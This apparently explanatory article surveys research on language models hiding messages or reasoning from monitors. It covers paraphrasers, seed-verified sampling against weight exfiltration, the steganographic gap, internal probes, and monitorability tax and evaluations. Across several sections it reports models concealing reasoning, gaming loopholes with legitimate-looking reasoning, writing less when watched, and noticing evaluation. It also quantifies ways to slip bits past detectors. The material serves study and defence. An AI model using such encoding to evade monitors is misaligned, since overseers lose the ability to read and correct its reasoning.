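In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to hide something, and *NEST* also supplied the code. Success shows that a model can follow such an instruction, but a model acting on its own would also need a reason to hide its reasoning and a code that it could later read back. *NEST* cites a test by Roger, who trained Claude 3.7 on paraphrased reasoning to look for unprompted encoding and found no sign of it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers also tried and failed to train models to reason in ways that a monitor would miss.

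Models seem to need much less prompting to leave things out of their reasoning. The models that learned to exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looked legitimate were not told to conceal the exploit or rewarded for misleading a monitor. The prompt for the mathematics task hinted at the loophole, which made it easy to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

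OpenAI found something similar when it instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, which Astra rarely did without being told to. If the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt merely mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed a substantial share of the successful attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught all of them. OpenAI calculated these rates only for successful attacks, so they don't show whether writing less made Astra fail more often.

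If models can tell when they are being tested, finding no unprompted hiding in tests is only weakly reassuring. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading that reasoning.

A model's failure to hide its reasoning when told to is also hard to interpret, because some models refuse. GPT-4.1 did better in Karpov's counting test than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to encode anything and then partly did so anyway. Its low score therefore understates what it could do if it complied, or if it had been trained for the task.

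The models that failed at hidden mathematics in *NEST* are also old by now, and the counting results had been improving with each generation. Claude Opus 4 averaged 43 per cent across all sequence lengths, Opus 4.1 averaged 45 and Opus 4.5 averaged 55. Newer evidence suggests that the different ways of hiding reasoning are improving at different rates. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested immediate answers, found that Astra scored 75 per cent at encoding hidden messages, against 74 for GPT-5.5, and that both scored 92 per cent at decoding them. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the share of competition mathematics problems solved without written working nearly doubled.

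## Tests of what monitors can do to make hiding costly

The proof that a hidden message need not lower quality holds only if the text arrives unaltered, the sender controls the random draws, and the monitor sees nothing except the text. A defender can try to break each of these conditions. Some defences push the sender to make her text worse, while others leave quality alone and reduce the number of bits she can send. Defending usually takes extra computation and sometimes lowers the quality of the text that honest users receive.

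### Paraphrasing

A paraphraser is a second model, usually a weaker one that the developer trusts, which rewrites a text before anyone else reads it. The text then no longer arrives unaltered, and the effect is like noise on a telephone line. Suppose each hidden bit decides between two words, and the paraphraser swaps the word with probability q. If the swaps are independent and affect both words equally, each choice can still carry

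C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

With q = 0.3, each word choice carries about 0.12 bits instead of 1, so Alice needs about 840 word choices to send 100 bits, instead of 100. With q = 0.5, nothing gets through. Simple repetition is less efficient than the formula allows. If Alice repeats a bit 11 times and Bob takes the majority, he still gets it wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

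Alice can still hide bits in features that the paraphraser has to preserve, such as which example an essay uses or the order of its arguments. These choices affect the essay's quality more often than the choice between "big" and "large" does. By erasing bits hidden in synonyms, paraphrasing can therefore push Alice toward hiding places that lower the essay's quality.

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They used programs to hide random bits in GPT-4's answers to general instructions and mathematics questions, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and ran a decoder to recover the bits. An automated judge assessed the answers' quality by comparing them with reference answers. Before any paraphrasing, the methods that hid more bits generally produced worse answers, although one watermarking method hid more bits and produced better answers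 than another.

Paraphrasing worked best when GPT-3.5 also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it. The best hiding methods then carried at most about three bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte of English is roughly 250 tokens, which could hold about 170 bits at the 0.67 bits per token measured in Llama 3's answers.

The paraphraser also affected honest users by measurably lowering the quality of answers that hid nothing. The mathematics test graded only how good the working looked, not whether the final answer was correct. Roger and Greenblatt expected a larger loss where exact wording matters, as in poetry. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added about 5 per cent to the bill and about 50 per cent to the waiting time.

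A weak paraphraser also has trouble replacing choices it can't evaluate. It might flag a large prime number in a cryptography program as a possible hidden message, yet be unable to produce another suitable prime. It might also be unable to determine whether swapping two steps would break a program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the original model when it makes an unusual choice where a standard one would do. This would leave the model less free to write good but unconventional answers.

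The 2023 figures come from old models and from hiding methods that people wrote. A capable model might find a code that survives paraphrasing better, and in Shportko's test part of the message did survive. Even at three bits per kilobyte, an average QwQ-32B chain of thought could carry about 140 bits, and Roger and Greenblatt warn that a single bit might let AI systems coordinate a sudden action.

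Paraphrasing can test for hidden information as well as filter it out. Anthropic researchers collected reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and had another model paraphrase it. They then trained one copy of the original base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original wording may have contained encoded reasoning. Roger's test of this kind on Claude 3.7 found no sign of encoded reasoning.

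Anwar and colleagues explain that either result is hard to interpret. A code would produce no difference if it survived paraphrasing, or if the base model failed to learn it from a limited number of examples. A difference could also appear even without a code, because the paraphraser left out a legitimate step. The developer pays for the extra training runs, which users don't notice.

### Controlling and checking the random draws

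Lowering the temperature leaves a sender less randomness to replace with a hidden message, and greedy decoding leaves none. It also reduces variety for users who want it, such as those asking for ten different drafts. An attacker who runs the sampler can ignore the temperature setting, so the provider needs a way to check which tokens the sampler should have chosen.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, inside ordinary replies. The proposed defence fixes the sampler's seed in advance. Given the seed and the model's probabilities, only one token is correct at each step, so the attacker has no random choices to replace with a message. A separate, trusted server re-runs the model on the same prompt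 and compares the tokens.

This check can expose a coupling that weaker checks would miss. Comparing a large sample of replies with the model's usual output can't reveal the coupling if the two distributions match. Recording some of the model's internal values alongside each reply shows that the text is consistent with the model, but not that it was sampled using the agreed random numbers.

Quality doesn't suffer, because a randomly chosen seed favours no particular reply. Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together, typically 3 to 10 times faster than a model generates them. Checking every reply would therefore add very roughly a tenth to a third to the computation used for generation. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the model correctly would give a stronger guarantee, but for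 a model the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

The main difficulty is that rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different runs, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. A verifier must tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide bits among them. If a share f of tokens can mismatch without raising suspicion, and each has one plausible alternative, the attacker can send at most H(f) bits per token, or about 0.04 bits when f is 0.4 per cent and 0.13 bits when it is 1.75 per cent.

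Rinberg and colleagues report that, on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5 per cent, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends about a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes that stolen data could fill all the traffic. Ordinary-looking text can hide only a small fraction of its own size, so the defence would slow a careful attacker by a smaller factor. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate as one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another.

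*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, found that false alarms were a serious problem. In honest traffic from four models, between 0.40 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, and between 41 and 87 per cent of replies contained at least one mismatch. The follow-up tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 classifier classified as dangerous. Within 250 replies, this rule raised an alarm in nearly every honest stream of traffic, yet it never caught an attacker who didn't know the seed. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tests only one way of using its classifier.

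The replacement method gathers weak evidence from many replies. It gives most weight to mismatches where the two leading tokens were not close, since rounding rarely explains those. Suppose such a mismatch appears in 10 per cent of honest replies. A score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 5.5 after a reply with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after a reply without one. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

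0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. If an attack raises the share of such replies to 40 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 replies. In the tests, the monitor raised an alarm at 200, and a theorem about such scores keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. That figure includes an allowance for errors in estimating the honest rates.

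The method caught attackers who didn't know the seed in every simulated stream, typically within 6 to 14 replies. They were hiding between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. Attackers who knew the seed could blend in better by hiding fewer bits:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Caught at lowest rate | Caught at middle rate | Caught at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0% (0.007 bits per token) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
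| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. A small rounding difference may change which parts they use and so produce larger errors, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker would need about 270 trillion tokens to steal a one-terabyte model, but only about 8,500 to steal a 256-bit key. The defence can therefore make bulk theft impractical, but it does not protect small secrets. The provider must also recalibrate it whenever the mix of prompts or the serving software changes.

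Re-running the model checks the software around it, but not the model itself. If a model hides information by changing its own probabilities, the trusted server will compute the same changed probabilities and find no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't cover this case.

When a model acts on its own, a shared code may be easier to prevent. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that the models it tested couldn't pass even short messages unnoticed under standard conditions, but could when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code. Withholding both doesn't make the output worse, but the developer has to monitor all of a model's working text and its contacts with other models.

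### The steganographic gap

Perfect security limits what a monitor can learn from a text, but the recipient presumably wants to use the message for something. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring that use. They give the same text to a receiver, who may know the code, and to a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability, who doesn't. Both then attempt a task, such as answering the question that the reasoning is about. The text's usable information for each reader is

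I = score with the text − score without it,

where each score is the best average that reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel),

and dividing it by I(receiver) gives the normalised gap. Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75, so three quarters of the text's usefulness is out of the sentinel's reach.

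This can detect even a perfect coupling because the monitor has access to more than the text. It also doesn't require a sample of text known to be clean.

Current models encode little of their reasoning on their own, so the researchers simulated encoded reasoning. In one experiment, they enciphered a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the sentinel, and the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In another, they trained models to track coin flips using code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the code words and about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. One model's accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when it read its own coded reasoning, compared with 35 for a model that had learned the task without a code. On this very easy task, at least, the code didn't make the reasoning less useful.

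A third experiment trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. The gap grew with training, but it was smaller when the sentinel was another version of GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model. Models from the same family may be better at reading each other's codes, or the newer models' stricter safeguards may have interfered.

The gap also depends on the task the monitor chooses. When a cipher changed words but left numbers intact, the sentinel could use the reasoning to solve mathematics problems as well as the receiver could, so there was almost no gap. But the sentinel couldn't spot remarks about being tested in the same text, so the gap for that task was large.

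Monitors can also use the gap to train a better paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for shrinking the gap and penalising it when the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by turning the code into something the sentinel could read, and the receiver kept its accuracy. The 2023 paraphraser, also meant to erase hidden information, had lowered quality. Coin flips are far simpler than real reasoning, so the method may not work as well on other tasks.

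The developer has to pay to run both readers with and without the text. The test also needs a trusted sentinel of comparable ability, which may not exist for the most capable models. A weaker sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap, because it had more to gain from reading the reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without its written reasoning, it gains nothing from the text, so the test has nothing to measure. The test would also miss a message meant for use much later.

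A gap of zero doesn't mean a text is harmless. In one experiment, a model learned to reveal loan applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, and used that tone to reproduce biased decisions with about 90 per cent accuracy. The sentinel could interpret the tone just as well as the receiver, so the gap was not positive.

### Looking inside the model

The developer can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to take a four-character secret from the prompt and hide it in a harmless-looking 32-token reply, without the help of a separate program. The models conveyed about 97 per cent of the bits correctly and the whole secret between 38 and 62 per cent of the time.

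Average scores on six standard benchmarks fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The models weren't hiding secrets during those benchmarks, so the drops measure the training's effect on general ability, not whether replies containing a secret were worse. The scores were also compared with those of the same models before this training, and harmless training might have lowered scores too.

The researchers tried to detect the hiding with probes, small statistical models trained to predict the secret from a language model's internal activity. They flagged a model if a probe predicted the secret more accurately than it would on the original model at every layer examined, with a threshold based on a 5 per cent false-positive rate. A linear probe and a small neural network each detected four of the five models, and together they detected all five. Further training could make both probes fail while the hidden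 channel kept working.

Two theorems explain how Westphal and colleagues restored detection. Let S be the secret, C the visible content, R the part of the internal activity that goes with that content, and N the part that reflects only incidental wording in the prompt. Suppose R looks just as it would in an innocent model, and someone who reads the output has at most δ bits of uncertainty left about the secret. The first theorem then states that

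synergy of R and N about S ≥ H(S | C) − δ.

Synergy is information that two things provide only in combination. Suppose a secret bit is 1 exactly when two coins land differently. One coin alone reveals nothing about the bit, but both together determine it. In the same way, a model that evades the probes must mix its secret with incidental variation.

According to the second theorem, R can't look innocent if the incidental variation has less entropy than H(S | C) − δ. A random four-character secret has about 26 bits of entropy, so hiding it from a probe while conveying it almost perfectly requires nearly 26 bits of incidental variation.

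A tester can remove much of that variation by using prompts that share a template and differ only in topic. With such prompts, both probes again separated all five models from the originals. The theorem guarantees that some trace remains, but not that a particular probe will find it. Real internal activity also may not divide as neatly as R and N do. Users lose no quality, because the testing can happen before release. The tester needs access to the model's internals and examples with known secrets, so the method is better suited to finding one kind of leak than an unknown message.

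Another possible warning sign is that a model is capable of encoded reasoning. In a December 2026 post, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and three co-authors aim to detect this capability through transfer learning, which is how training on one task affects a model's ability to do another. A capability test that didn't depend on a model's cooperation would be useful, since refusals made the results of *NEST* hard to interpret.

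### Making the model write more down

A model can also keep reasoning from a monitor by not writing it down. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations measure how much a monitor misses for this and other reasons. The suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the written steps reveal which one the model used. A third kind tests whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

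*Monitoring Monitorability* scores each monitor by

share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72, while a coin flip scores 0.25 and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't change merely because a model cheats more often, so researchers can use it to compare models.

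To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of 100, then compared them at equal ability in science, mathematics and programming. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor. If the developer instead spent the extra computation on longer reasoning by the larger model, that model would be slightly more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the capability given up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

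The provider pays for the computation and may pass the cost on to customers, who may also wait longer for an answer. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one middle-sized model didn't fit the pattern of the others. In a separate study in March 2026, OpenAI found that larger models had more control over their reasoning text and that models had less control when they reasoned for longer, which is another reason to prefer small models that reason at length.

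This defence makes it harder for a model to do without written reasoning, but it doesn't stop the model from passing a hidden message. A chain of thought ten times as long can hold about ten times as many hidden bits, if its entropy per token stays the same. A developer worried about both problems would need to combine longer reasoning with another defence, such as paraphrasing.

Follow-up questions can provide more reasoning without slowing every answer, because the developer runs the extra computation only when a case needs closer inspection. OpenAI asked models whether they had used a hint or done something suspicious, then gave the monitor both their reasoning about the follow-up question and their reply. Monitoring improved, especially when the original reasoning was short. The replies alone helped less because they contained less revealing information than the reasoning.

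Most of these results date from December 2025, when OpenAI saw no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it then used. OpenAI has since forecast that monitorability will decline, and if it does, the tax may grow. The company is releasing datasets and reference code from the evaluations, which lets other developers measure the change in their own models.

Training can also directly reward a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that does this without a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models that other training had made harder to monitor, and in ordinary models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The developer pays for the extra training. But a code that only the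 model can read could also contain information about the output and earn the reward. In the earlier experiments with the equation-solving model, one run with a similar reward ended in reasoning that the monitor couldn't read.
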